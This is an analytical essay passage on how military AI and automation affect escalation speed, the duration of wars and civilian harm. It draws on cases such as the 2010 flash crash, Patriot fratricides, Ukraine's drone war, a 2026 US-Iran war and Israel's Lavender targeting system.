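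Time has practical value because it lets people find mistakes. Diplomats also need it to interpret an adversary's intentions and open channels of communication, as Al Majalla's *Artificial intelligence is rewriting the rules of war and peace* points out. The August article also values "moral time-space" for a purely moral reason, arguing that a person should feel doubt before killing even when the machine is right. Evidence from accidents and experiments can test only the practical claims.

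Al Majalla also cites a Global Peace Index 2026 estimate that the time between detecting a target and attacking it has fallen from nearly a day to five seconds in some systems. Five seconds is the fastest case, and it describes a single attack rather than an exchange between two armies.

### A minute of automated fire

Suppose that two automated forces trade attacks, with a reply every five seconds, and that each reply uses r times the force of the attack it answers. A minute allows 12 replies. If r is 1.2, the twelfth reply has about nine times the force of the attack that began the exchange. If r is 0.8, it has only about 7% of that force. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

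Whether the fighting grows or dies down depends on the response rule, but faster replies leave people less time to correct a bad rule. If each reply took an hour, an r of 1.2 would still increase the force ninefold, but a minister would have half a day to telephone the other capital. At five seconds a reply, the force doubles in about 20 seconds.

The two sides may follow different rules. If A answers with 1.5 times the force it receives and B with 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.9, and the exchange slowly fades. If B answers with 0.8 times instead, each pair multiplies the force by 1.2, and it triples in a minute even though B always replies with less than it received.

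Bad measurements can have the same effect. If both armies choose restraint, with an r of 0.9, but their sensors overestimate the force of every attack by 30%, the real r is 1.17 and the violence grows more than sixfold in a minute.

A real battle would soon stop matching this calculation, because ships run out of missiles and drones need time to reach their targets. Cyberattacks have fewer such limits, so an exchange at this pace is more likely to happen in cyberspace.

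### A market crash and three military errors

The usual analogy is a stock market crash on 6 May 2010, when American share indices that were already down more than 4% lost another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two American market regulators described the mechanism in a joint report that September. An investment firm had started an automated programme to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. The firm had set the programme to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders' algorithms bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the programme sell faster.

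The futures exchange's software then halted trading for five seconds, and prices steadied. Each firm's rule may have looked sensible on its own, but nobody had tested how the rules would interact. Armies would have a worse version of this problem, because they keep their rules for opening fire secret from their opponents.

The analogy is much weaker when it comes to stopping. The exchange could halt every trader in its market at once, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. No one has the power to halt two armies at once, and the deaths they cause can't be reversed.

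Horowitz and Kahn linked the Patriot accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq to automation bias, and a little more time might have prevented one of them. On 23 March a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile that homes in on radars. The American crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

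Between these accidents, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired a missile at the radar. It belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt. The shot was one step in an action-reaction spiral between units on the same side, whose shared commanders could resolve it. Two enemies would have had no shared commander and good reason to believe that the attack was deliberate.

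People made the final decision in the Tornado case, so human control alone was not enough. A minute is very little time for a crew trained to trust the machine and fire early.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had more time to assess a warning and used it better. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), he was on duty outside Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. He was supposed to report an attack, but he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right: the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed any.

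His first reason rested on what he thought American leaders might plausibly do. Satellites could not measure that, so a faster computer with the same satellite data would have reached the same wrong answer sooner.

Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had believed the machine, though that may be too strong, since his superiors would still have had a few minutes to doubt the warning. Horowitz describes two ways AI could remove this human check. A government might trust the system enough to do without a watch officer, or the officer might stay but trust it too much to question it. Developers would also have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, warns that engineers are designing current military AI specifically to shorten the time an officer like Petrov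 would have to doubt a warning.

A more recent error involved AI but developed much more slowly than machine speed. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts CNN's report that American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because they believed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed that the incident "almost started a war". The preparations took long enough for someone to catch the error, but an automated system given the same false report might have acted on it within seconds.

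Still, people who have extra time to doubt may not use it. In 1914 European leaders had five weeks between the assassination in Sarajevo and a general war.

### What players did with autonomous forces

No known battle has yet followed the course that The Economist fears, so the remaining evidence comes mostly from games. The most relevant is a wargame of a conflict with conventional weapons, in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Players had crewed and uncrewed systems, and could change how much the autonomous ones did without human approval. They varied this level of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended.

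Handing the decision to fire to a machine may be a convincing signal of resolve because the commander can no longer back down, and it is dangerous for the same reason. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells Horowitz's alternative version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships blockade Cuba with autonomous weapons that will fire at any Soviet ship that crosses the line. If Soviet leaders believe this, they know that the choice between peace and war is theirs, and they may turn back. But it's hard to prove that the weapons will fire on their own. If Soviet leaders suspect a bluff and their ships sail on, the weapons fire anyway, and President Kennedy has no chance to reconsider.

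The RAND researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. If an enemy ship slows down and turns its guns away, a captain may hold fire, but software that looks only for threats might just record another warship within range.

The game was exploratory. It shows that autonomous forces can cause inadvertent escalation, but not how often they would. The designers had to make assumptions about how future weapons would behave, and the players knew that nobody would die.

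Another RAND experiment helps explain why armies may take people out of the decision despite these risks. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in small battles. Opponents could exploit weaknesses in the remotely operated vehicles that the autonomous ones did not have. Governments also want speed. The Lowy Institute quotes Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, urging the armed forces to "accelerate like hell", and the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) notes that when one army makes decisions faster, its rivals feel pressure to do the same.

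A later exercise gave a more reassuring result. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology's study of AI in nuclear command, combined interviews and panel discussions with a tabletop exercise in which players were more confident in human sources of advice than in machines. But players who know that a study is about AI may be unusually wary of it, and an officer who has worked with a reliable system for a year may be less wary. The study also confirmed that the advantage of moving first could speed up the spread of AI tools, and that an attacker could feed false data to an algorithm and cause either paralysis or inadvertent escalation.

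Stanford HAI cites a 2021 study in which wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. This is weak evidence about speed, because designers may have used more automation in the kinds of game where nuclear weapons were likely to come up anyway. Games in which language models make all the decisions are no easier to interpret. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes one about a border dispute between nuclear powers and concludes that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

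### Why runaway escalation may not happen

Programmers can choose an r below 1. Machines don't panic or want revenge, so an automated force with a restrained rule might be calmer than gunners who have just watched their friends die. This is a good argument against the claim that machines must escalate, but it is weaker as a prediction, because a government that wants to deter attacks has a reason to threaten replies stronger than the attacks. Even when both sides choose restraint, sensors that overestimate attacks can undo it, as the example shows.

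Experience with air defence is more encouraging. For decades armed forces have had systems that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for a person, and no such system is known to have started a war. But these weapons mostly destroy things already flying towards the ship or base they protect. Shooting down a missile kills nobody on the other side and gives the attacker little to retaliate for, so r is close to zero. An automatic strike on the ship that launched the missile could kill its crew and provoke a response. Al Majalla makes a similar distinction between intercepting an object within a defined zone and deciding that a human being is a target. The record therefore supports automatic interception but provides little evidence about automatic retaliation.

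Leaders also want to keep control. Horowitz argues that they dislike limiting their own options when a conflict might escalate, and that armies test their systems strictly because unsafe systems make poor weapons. A minute of fighting between drones also need not lead to war, because two presidents who want to avoid one could agree to call it a malfunction.

They would find that much harder if the same minute had killed 200 sailors. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, only the teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Human control over the next decision matters less if the machines' actions have already made it politically harder to make peace.

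Fast conventional fighting could also weaken leaders' control of nuclear weapons. A government that doubts its nuclear forces would survive a first strike might fear losing a war before it had time to consider using them. Horowitz warns that it could respond by allowing local commanders to launch, or by planning to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack.

### Firing limits, pauses and hotlines

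An army can limit what its weapons do on their own, without its enemy's agreement. It might allow them only to intercept, confine them to a certain area, or let them fire ten times before a person has to authorise more. A ten-shot limit would cap the damage from a badly chosen r. However, an enemy who discovers the limit could send enough cheap decoys to use up the ten shots and then launch the real attack.

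An automatic pause would allow more firing but stop it at a set moment. In the example with an r of 1.2, a pause after 30 seconds would limit the increase to threefold instead of ninefold. But the side that pauses first may lose the fight, as a second example with invented numbers illustrates.

1. A and B each have 100 drones. Every five seconds, each side destroys a number of enemy drones equal to a tenth of its own.
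2. If both keep firing, they lose drones at the same rate and neither gains an advantage.
3. If A pauses for five seconds and B doesn't, A falls to 90 drones while B still has 100.
4. When A resumes, B destroys more drones in each round than A does, and the gap keeps growing. After about 75 more seconds A has no drones left and B has about 40.

If both sides paused, neither would lose any more drones. Each side may prefer that to a fight and still refuse to stop first, because it can't tell whether the other will stop too. Defences make stopping first less risky. If A stops attacking but keeps its interceptors running, and they defeat four in five of B's attacks, A loses two drones during the pause instead of ten, which still leaves it slightly behind B.

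During the 2010 flash crash, the exchange halted trading for everyone, so no trader had to stop first. Two armies could copy this only by agreeing beforehand to stop at a trigger both can observe, such as the loss of a certain number of aircraft. Each would still have to trust that the other's software contained the rule.

Restraint is easier before the fighting starts. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes a tabletop game by CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution, in which the United States and China sent large uncrewed forces into a crisis in the South China Sea. The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft even if China refused to join or broke its promises. Existing rules for ships and planes suit these machines poorly, since some require a lookout on duty at all times. Tom Shugart,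 the retired submarine commander who convened the game, argues that the United States would give up little because it would probably program its machines to follow such rules anyway. Its own vehicles would also stop adding to the confusion.

His reasoning is convincing for rules that prevent collisions and dangerous approaches, but it doesn't extend easily to a pause during a battle. Chinese doctrine and naval history both emphasise the decisive advantage of striking first, and a fleet that expects an enemy strike has little reason to wait.

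Hotlines are slower than any of these safeguards. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year. Even a direct line can't interrupt the first minute of automated fire, but it can help leaders explain what happened and prevent a deliberate second round if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

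Red Horizon, a simulation described by Harvard's Davis Center, gave participants 50 seconds to stop automated systems from launching missiles. They asked how to shut the systems down, whether Russia and China could see what was happening, and how to signal that it was an error. Nobody could recall the missiles after launch, so one player had to cancel each system by hand. Fifty seconds is too short to write and translate a message to two rival governments. The governments involved would need to agree beforehand on a signal for a malfunction and have some way to verify it, because a government planning a surprise attack could send the same signal.

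## Does AI make wars harder to end?

In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other with drones, jets and long-range missiles, and stopped after four days. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the two armies were still fighting more than four years later along a front that had moved little. Firing limits and hotlines help in a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan, but they do little in Ukraine, where leaders have had years to think and have kept fighting.

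Wars were hard to end before armies had AI. War Room (2026), a journal of the US Army War College, quotes President Obama's 2014 remark about Afghanistan that it is "harder to end wars than it is to begin them". American forces stayed for another seven years, and the Taliban won. The August article doesn't discuss how wars end, so the case that AI makes them harder to end has to come from other sources.

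### Why fighting stops

Fearon's theory of why wars start also suggests why they end. Governments can bluff before a war, but once the fighting begins, both sides learn whether an army can take a town and how many losses its government will accept. As their expectations of the outcome draw closer, there should eventually be a settlement both prefer to more fighting. A stalemate can be as informative as a victory, because it shows that neither side is about to win.

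Two things can keep a war going even when both sides agree about who is stronger. One is distrust. If A expects B to use a ceasefire to rearm and attack again, A may think it will be safe only if B is disarmed or defeated. The other is a leader's fear of punishment at home. A president who expects to lose office or go to prison after anything short of victory has a reason to fight on with a 10% chance of winning, even if a compromise would be much better for the country. The political scientist Hein Goemans explained German leaders' conduct in the First World War partly by this fear.

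Extending the earlier example shows how lower losses from fighting could delay a settlement. Suppose that A gives itself a 70% chance of winning the province and B gives itself 60%. These add up to 130%, so they disagree by 0.30 of the province's value. They can settle once the disagreement is smaller than their combined expected losses from fighting on. Suppose also that each month of fighting removes a tenth of the remaining disagreement. The table gives the first month in which a deal is possible, using illustrative numbers.

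| What happens to the disagreement | Combined costs of 0.20 | Combined costs of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting removes a tenth of it each month | Month 4 | Month 20 |
| The same, but new weapons add 0.01 each month | Month 7 | Never |

The sides never reach a deal in the last case because their disagreement can't fall below 0.10. At that level, fighting reduces the disagreement by 0.01 a month and new weapons increase it by the same amount. A disagreement of 0.10 prevents peace only when war is cheap.

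A longer war is not necessarily worse. A 20-month war kills fewer people than a four-month war if its average monthly death toll is less than a fifth as high.

### How machines could prolong a war

If machines replace soldiers, fewer families have a reason to demand peace. Gartzke's point about resolve also applies here, because a government that carries on after losing 10,000 drones in a month has shown its ability to buy drones more than its determination to fight.

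Cheap production also lets both sides replace what they lose. Ukraine made 3 million drones in 2025 and plans to make more than 7 million in 2026, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War* (Feldstein, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, Davis (2025) expects such production to accelerate, partly because of Jevons's paradox, in which total consumption of something may rise when it becomes cheaper to use.

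But an army can also run out of people to operate its drones. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay for Noema magazine, Arquilla notes that Ukraine has thousands more drones than trained operators. Autonomy, rather than lower prices, would remove that limit.

New weapons and software can keep both sides hopeful, which adds to the disagreement in the table. In *Wars*, an essay published in The Economist on 28 May 2026, the magazine's departing defence editor, Shashank Joshi, quotes a British air vice-marshal who says that armed forces now change code every few days, need a larger software upgrade about every six weeks and probably change hardware within six months. Such changes can have large effects; Russian jamming, for example, cut the hit rate of American Excalibur guided shells from 70% to 6% in a few months. A general who is losing in March may therefore reasonably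 hope for better results in May, and both governments learn less from a bad month of fighting about how the war will end.

Distrust could also grow, because some of these capabilities are easy to hide during a ceasefire. Counting tanks would be much easier for inspectors than telling whether a remotely piloted drone also has software that lets it choose targets, and an army could install that software the day after the inspectors leave. Joshi points out that drone makers use supply chains much like those for consumer electronics, so inspectors couldn't easily tell from a factory's purchases what it was making. If neither side can check what the other is doing, each has more reason to suspect that a pause will help its enemy.

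Drones do not always prolong wars. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenian armour in 2020 and won in 44 days. India and Pakistan also used many drones in their four-day conflict.

### The kill zone in Ukraine

In eastern Ukraine, drones have made it deadly to move anywhere near the front. A pilot hidden several kilometres back can spot a vehicle and fly a small drone into it. Such drones, together with artillery, fortifications and satellite communications, created a danger zone that was once about 5 kilometres deep. The Economist reported in May 2026 that it was now often closer to 30. In February, Ukrainian soldiers joining comrades in the town of Myrnohrad could not drive there and had to creep through the forests, which could take weeks.

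An attacker normally breaks through by gathering a large force in one place, and such a force is easy to find from the air. According to RUSI's *Four Years On*, Russia seems to have given up on dramatic breakthroughs and now tries to wear Ukraine's forces down. Arquilla writes that Russian troops have gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916.

The stalemate in Ukraine has persisted despite heavy losses on both sides. The Economist estimates that between 1.1 million and 1.4 million Russian soldiers have been killed or wounded, equal to one in 25 of the country's men under 50. Ukraine's losses are smaller but equal to one in 16 of its pre-war population aged 18 to 49. Robots spare some soldiers. Ukrainian forces used uncrewed ground vehicles for more than 24,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, including evacuating the wounded. But both governments have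 kept fighting through human losses that should have created enormous pressure for peace, so the replacement of soldiers by machines doesn't explain why this war has lasted.

Cheap production and constant adaptation explain much better why the war in Ukraine is hard to end. When jammers began to cut the radio links to drones, Russia pioneered control through fibre-optic cable, which both sides now use. The Carnegie Endowment describes continuous experimentation on the battlefield, with Ukraine ahead in some areas and Russia in others. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of Starlink satellite links, which had let Russian pilots steer drones in real time over very long distances. Such advantages seldom last long enough to settle the war, but another always seems possible.

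AI has contributed less to the stalemate than remotely piloted drones have. One Ukrainian operator may now guide several drones towards the battle and choose their targets before software takes over for the final attack. Arquilla credits AI drones with helping to hold back a much larger Russian force. But Ukraine expanded its use of them mostly over the past year, after the front had already stalled.

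Military experts disagree about how long the stalemate will last. Valery Zaluzhny, formerly Ukraine's commander-in-chief, considers large, fast advances "unattainable" until robots fight robots at machine speed. Stephen Biddle of Columbia University thinks the revolution in sensors is easy to exaggerate, and expects lasers, jammers and other defences to give ground troops some relief. William Owen, who advises the British army, argues that better trained and equipped forces would never have got stuck.

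Events on the battlefield partly support the doubters. One Ukrainian brigade needed more than 60 small drones to stop two "turtle tanks", armoured vehicles with heavy extra protection, and one would still have got through if its gearbox hadn't failed. Rob Lee, who studies the war, compares it to the First World War just before new tactics broke the trench lines in 1918. He expects Ukraine to blind Russia's drone pilots in small areas and send armour through the gaps.

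Even a breakthrough might not bring peace, because Ukraine has little reason to trust the Russian government, which took Ukrainian territory in 2014 and invaded again in 2022. That distrust would make the war hard to settle even if neither army used drones.

### The 2026 war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. President Trump said his goal was to "eliminate imminent threats from the Iranian regime", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

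Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum that declared an "immediate and permanent" end to military operations, reopened the strait and gave negotiators 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons, and the United States committed to lifting its sanctions (Davenport, 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

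Before the end of June, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and struck back. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum "over" (Tobin, Brody and colleagues, *Iran War Update*, 2026), and both sides resumed fire. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) of 7 December describes stalled talks, an American naval blockade and continuing strikes, though the fighting was far less intense than in the spring. The most violent phase lasted less than six weeks, but the war had not ended after nine months.

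AI clearly helped make that first phase so intense. The Americans used the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from Palantir. According to Feldstein, it ranked targets, generated coordinates and recommended weapons for officers to approve. The system included Anthropic's language model Claude. According to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*, Claude turned intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts.

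American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the April ceasefire, an average of about 330 a day. Arquilla puts the pace in the opening weeks at about 500 a day. Feldstein writes that the Pentagon needed 2,000 people to generate about 20,000 strikes in the 2003 Iraq war, and that by 2020 twenty soldiers with Maven could handle as much work. The Pentagon wants to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each of twenty soldiers 72 seconds per decision if they shared them equally.

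This speed did not force Iran to give in. By the ceasefire, American planners had largely run out of valuable targets, so a system that produced ten times as many targets a day would have added little. Yet American intelligence later indicated that Iran still had about 75% of its missile launchers and 70% of its missiles, and had restored 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. Arquilla compares the campaign with the bombing of North Korea and North Vietnam, which also failed to bring victory. Bombing alone has rarely won a war, and AI sped up the bombing without changing that. Joshi adds that armies may come to treat the number of targets they hit as a substitute for strategy, as American forces in Vietnam did with body counts.

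Cheap weapons explain more of Iran's endurance. A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, and a ballistic missile costs $1 million to $2 million. A Patriot interceptor costs about $3.7 million, and defenders usually fire two, so stopping one Shahed that way costs roughly 150 to 370 times as much as the drone. Defenders also have cheaper methods, and one drone manufacturer estimates the overall cost ratio at between 10 and 70 to one.

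Before the ceasefire, Iran launched more than 1,300 missiles and 4,400 drone attacks. At those prices, and assuming one drone per attack, the drones cost at most about $220 million and the missiles between $1.3 billion and $2.6 billion. The United States spent more than $25 billion. In May a Pentagon official raised the estimate to $29 billion, which excludes damage to American bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* (2026).

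But Feldstein estimates that the war did $270 billion of damage to Iran's economy, or 57% of a year's output. Iran's leaders kept fighting despite that damage. They could go on hurting a much stronger enemy with missiles, drones, mines, small boats and a coastline on the strait, none of which depended on AI.

The American side offers a better test of whether low losses reduce the pressure for peace. By mid-April the fighting had killed 13 American service members and at least 3,000 people in Iran, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Iran latest* (2026). Iran also shot down two dozen uncrewed Reaper drones worth more than $700 million. From early March, the House and Senate rejected nine measures to end the hostilities. These votes fit the August argument, although Congress might have voted the same way after heavier losses.

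Voters noticed the war anyway, because it raised the price of petrol. L'Orient Today's *US, Iran reach preliminary agreement to end war, signing set for Friday* describes the war as a political liability for Trump before the November elections, in which the Republicans lost control of Congress. Iran had found a way to increase one of Kant's burdens that machines don't remove. But members of Trump's own party also insisted that any deal shut down Iran's nuclear programme completely. Domestic politics therefore pushed him towards peace but also made the terms harder to agree.

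Distrust is the most convincing reason why the war has not ended. "There is no trust," the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 6 December, accusing the Americans of starting wars or breaking agreements in the middle of negotiations. The United States can't easily check Iran's promises, because Iran has kept international inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since the shorter war of June 2025. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said the June memorandum did not bind his country, so an American promise could not guarantee Iran peace.

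Iran's leaders were divided too. On 23 July Iran reportedly rejected an American ceasefire proposal, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026). In an update five days later, the institute judged that Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Revolutionary Guards, had often overruled Araghchi and the president, who were both readier to compromise. In August, officials managing the economy warned that its decline could threaten the regime, but some of the most senior leaders still refused to make concessions.

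These disputes over uranium, Israel and power in Tehran would exist even if people had picked every target without AI. AI may have encouraged American leaders to expect a quick victory, but there is no good evidence of that either, and it would help explain why the war began rather than how long it lasted.

### Will stalemates put leaders off war?

Joshi's "Easier to start, harder to win" has much better evidence that wars are harder to win than that they are easier to start. Its evidence that they are easier to start consists of two wars that leaders apparently expected to win easily, and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's count of 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Only eight of those were between states, and a count can't show that technology caused them. Joshi also acknowledges that great powers may simply be blundering into bad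 wars as they always have.

"Harder to win" also differs from "harder to end". A government that sees it can't win may withdraw, as the Americans eventually did from Afghanistan. And if leaders know beforehand that they probably can't win, they may not attack. The Economist's *Smart tech is making war a dumber choice*, a newsletter about Joshi's essay, concludes that technology has made it cheaper for weak states to resist strong ones, which is one more reason to be wary of starting a war by choice. In the bargaining model, expecting years of fighting raises an attacker's cost of war, which makes war less likely.

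In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant relayed a forecast that cheap drones and missiles would keep producing costly, indecisive conflicts for another decade. The analyst Jennifer Kavanagh doubts that leaders will learn from such conflicts to avoid force. *La guerra moderna* ("Modern war", 2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español, reports her view that victory has become harder because small states can now survive against much stronger ones. She still expects countries with powerful armed forces to find force attractive whenever other methods look useless or too slow.

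Kavanagh argues that governments are instead learning to avoid a stalemate by doing more damage. They are buying missiles that fly further, carry larger warheads and are harder to intercept, even though bombing has seldom made an enemy give in. Fear of a long war could therefore make the next one escalate faster, because an army that expects to get stuck after a month has a strong reason to use everything it has in the first week.

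So far the record supports Kavanagh more than the newsletter. Leaders have several recent wars to learn from and can choose the one that went well. The United States attacked Iran while the stalemate in Ukraine was in plain view. American leaders may have thought the stalemate irrelevant because they planned an air campaign rather than an invasion. Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, then head of Britain's armed forces, made a similar distinction in a 2025 speech, saying that Britain would fight less like the armies in Ukraine and more like Israel, whose aircraft had destroyed Iran's air defences in a single night.

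Using up weapons in one war can restrain a government from fighting another, even if it has learned nothing from the first. Feldstein reports that the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles at Iran and used about half its stock of long-range stealth cruise missiles, which has made it less ready to fight another war. That restraint will last only until manufacturers replace the missiles.

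### Can AI help to make peace?

If distrust and disagreement about the likely outcome keep wars going, AI could help end them by making promises easier to check. The sensors that expose soldiers in Ukraine could also monitor a ceasefire line, and software could search the images for tanks moving up or trenches being extended. An army that knows it can't mass troops unseen has less to gain from breaking the ceasefire, so its opponent can stop fighting with less fear of attack.

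The June ceasefire with Iran suggests that such a system would need to trace attacks quickly. The ceasefire broke down over drone attacks on two ships that the United States blamed on Iran. At the end of November Iran was again denying responsibility for an attack on Kuwait, ABC News reported. Many Iranian units had been fighting under decentralised command, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026), so an attack after a ceasefire might come from a local commander who had ignored his orders or never received them. Software that traced a drone to its launch site within an hour could help the two governments treat such an attack as one unit acting on its own. It couldn't show what leaders in Tehran had ordered, and both sides would have to trust whoever ran it.

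Detecting ceasefire violations doesn't stop them. After 2014, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe flew drones over eastern Ukraine and recorded an enormous number of violations, but Russia still launched its full-scale invasion.

In mediation, software could translate proposals, find points on which two drafts agree, or sort the opinions of thousands of people who will not take part in the talks. The United Nations has tried sorting opinions this way in online consultations in Libya and Yemen. So far, hardly any evidence shows that such tools have shortened a war. They seem most useful when negotiators have overlooked a deal that both sides would accept, and least so when one side expects the other to break any agreement.

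Vision of Humanity also says AI could help warn of escalation and record and verify war crimes, but it finds the work on AI for peace fragmented and underfunded, while AI for fighting develops much faster. Work on peace also needs time. After the talks in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, mediators announced working groups on monitoring and on resolving disputes between the United States and Iran. The ceasefire broke down about a week later, before the groups could have built much.

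## Do more accurate weapons offset more frequent strikes?

Even if AI does nothing to prevent or shorten wars, it might make them less deadly for civilians. A more accurate missile is less likely to hit the building next door, and an analyst with better information is less likely to mistake a farmer for a fighter. The August article accepts that AI can make strikes more accurate but argues that it also makes the use of force more likely. The effect on civilians depends on both the harm each strike does and the number of strikes.

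### Could machines apply moral limits?

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 which concluded that nobody could program autonomous weapons for ground combat to comply with the Geneva Conventions, because the software could not distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, he writes that recent advances in AI have changed his mind.

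Omand begins with the questions a soldier already has to answer before firing: whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, what the attack would achieve, how many civilians it would probably kill, whether another method could harm fewer people, and whether there is time to wait. He thinks commanders could express these trade-offs as numerical weights.

Suppose a commander assigns 10 points to destroying a rocket launcher and subtracts 4 points for each expected civilian death. The weapon attacks if two deaths are expected, which leaves a score of 2, but not if three are. If the weapon estimates only a 60% chance that the object is a launcher, the target is worth 6 points, and the weapon does not attack at two expected deaths either.

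A log would preserve these weights, but a soldier who decides in three seconds under fire leaves no record of the reasoning. Omand expects such systems to make fewer errors than people, but gives no test results. He doesn't claim that machines would be moral agents, and he thinks war at sea poses easier problems than war in a crowded city.

The proposal's weakness is that the machine applies whatever limit the commander sets. If the commander subtracts 0.5 points per death instead of 4, the same weapon will attack a launcher with 19 civilians beside it and keep a complete record of the attack. Omand would hold the commander responsible, but that requires someone outside the army to see the record.

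Machines also don't feel anger, which defenders count in their favour. An Israeli intelligence officer who worked with targeting software in Gaza, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, trusted it over colleagues who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. But in this case the lack of anger also made it easier to go on killing. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier."

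### Harm per strike and total harm

*Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), written by two law professors for the Lieber Institute, points out that a strike counts as precise if it hits its intended target, even if someone chose the wrong target. On 28 February 2026 an American strike killed more than 156 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab, Iran. According to Moffett, the targeting data still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military compound, though the two had been separated years earlier.

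A fall in civilian deaths per strike may not reduce total civilian deaths. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes that kill 200 civilians. New software halves the deaths per strike, from two to one, but also finds enough targets for the army to make 300 strikes, which kill 300 civilians. Total deaths rise whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than deaths per strike fall, which in this example means any number above 200 strikes.

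The war on Iran shows how a low rate of civilian deaths per target can still produce a high total. The Lieber Institute article cites reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths there, and raises the question of why civilian harm stays so high if the new systems are more precise. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets, so there was roughly one civilian death for every eight American targets, and fewer deaths per target if we also count Israel's targets. Each strike may have been fairly precise by historical standards.

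Defenders of precision can fairly reply that more strikes a month need not mean more strikes in total. That holds only if armies don't find more targets as they become able to attack more. If winning a war takes 600 strikes, raising the pace from 100 a month to 300 shortens it from six months to two. If better accuracy also cuts civilian deaths from two per strike to one, the war kills 600 civilians instead of 1,200. The extra air strikes might also replace something worse, such as an artillery barrage or a ground assault on a city, so a full count of deaths has to cover the whole campaign.

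### What Lavender did

Israel's war in Gaza is the most closely studied case of software that produced targets in bulk. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They described a decision-support system called Lavender that marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army often bombed the marked men at home at night, with their families, because they were easier to find there. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man had entered his house.

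Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German site Netzpolitik. Developers give the software data on a small number of confirmed militants and on a large population whose status they don't know. It finds patterns that the militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they match. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, that suggests these patterns could include being in a chat group with a suspect or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Civilians who have fled their homes in a war also change phones and addresses repeatedly.

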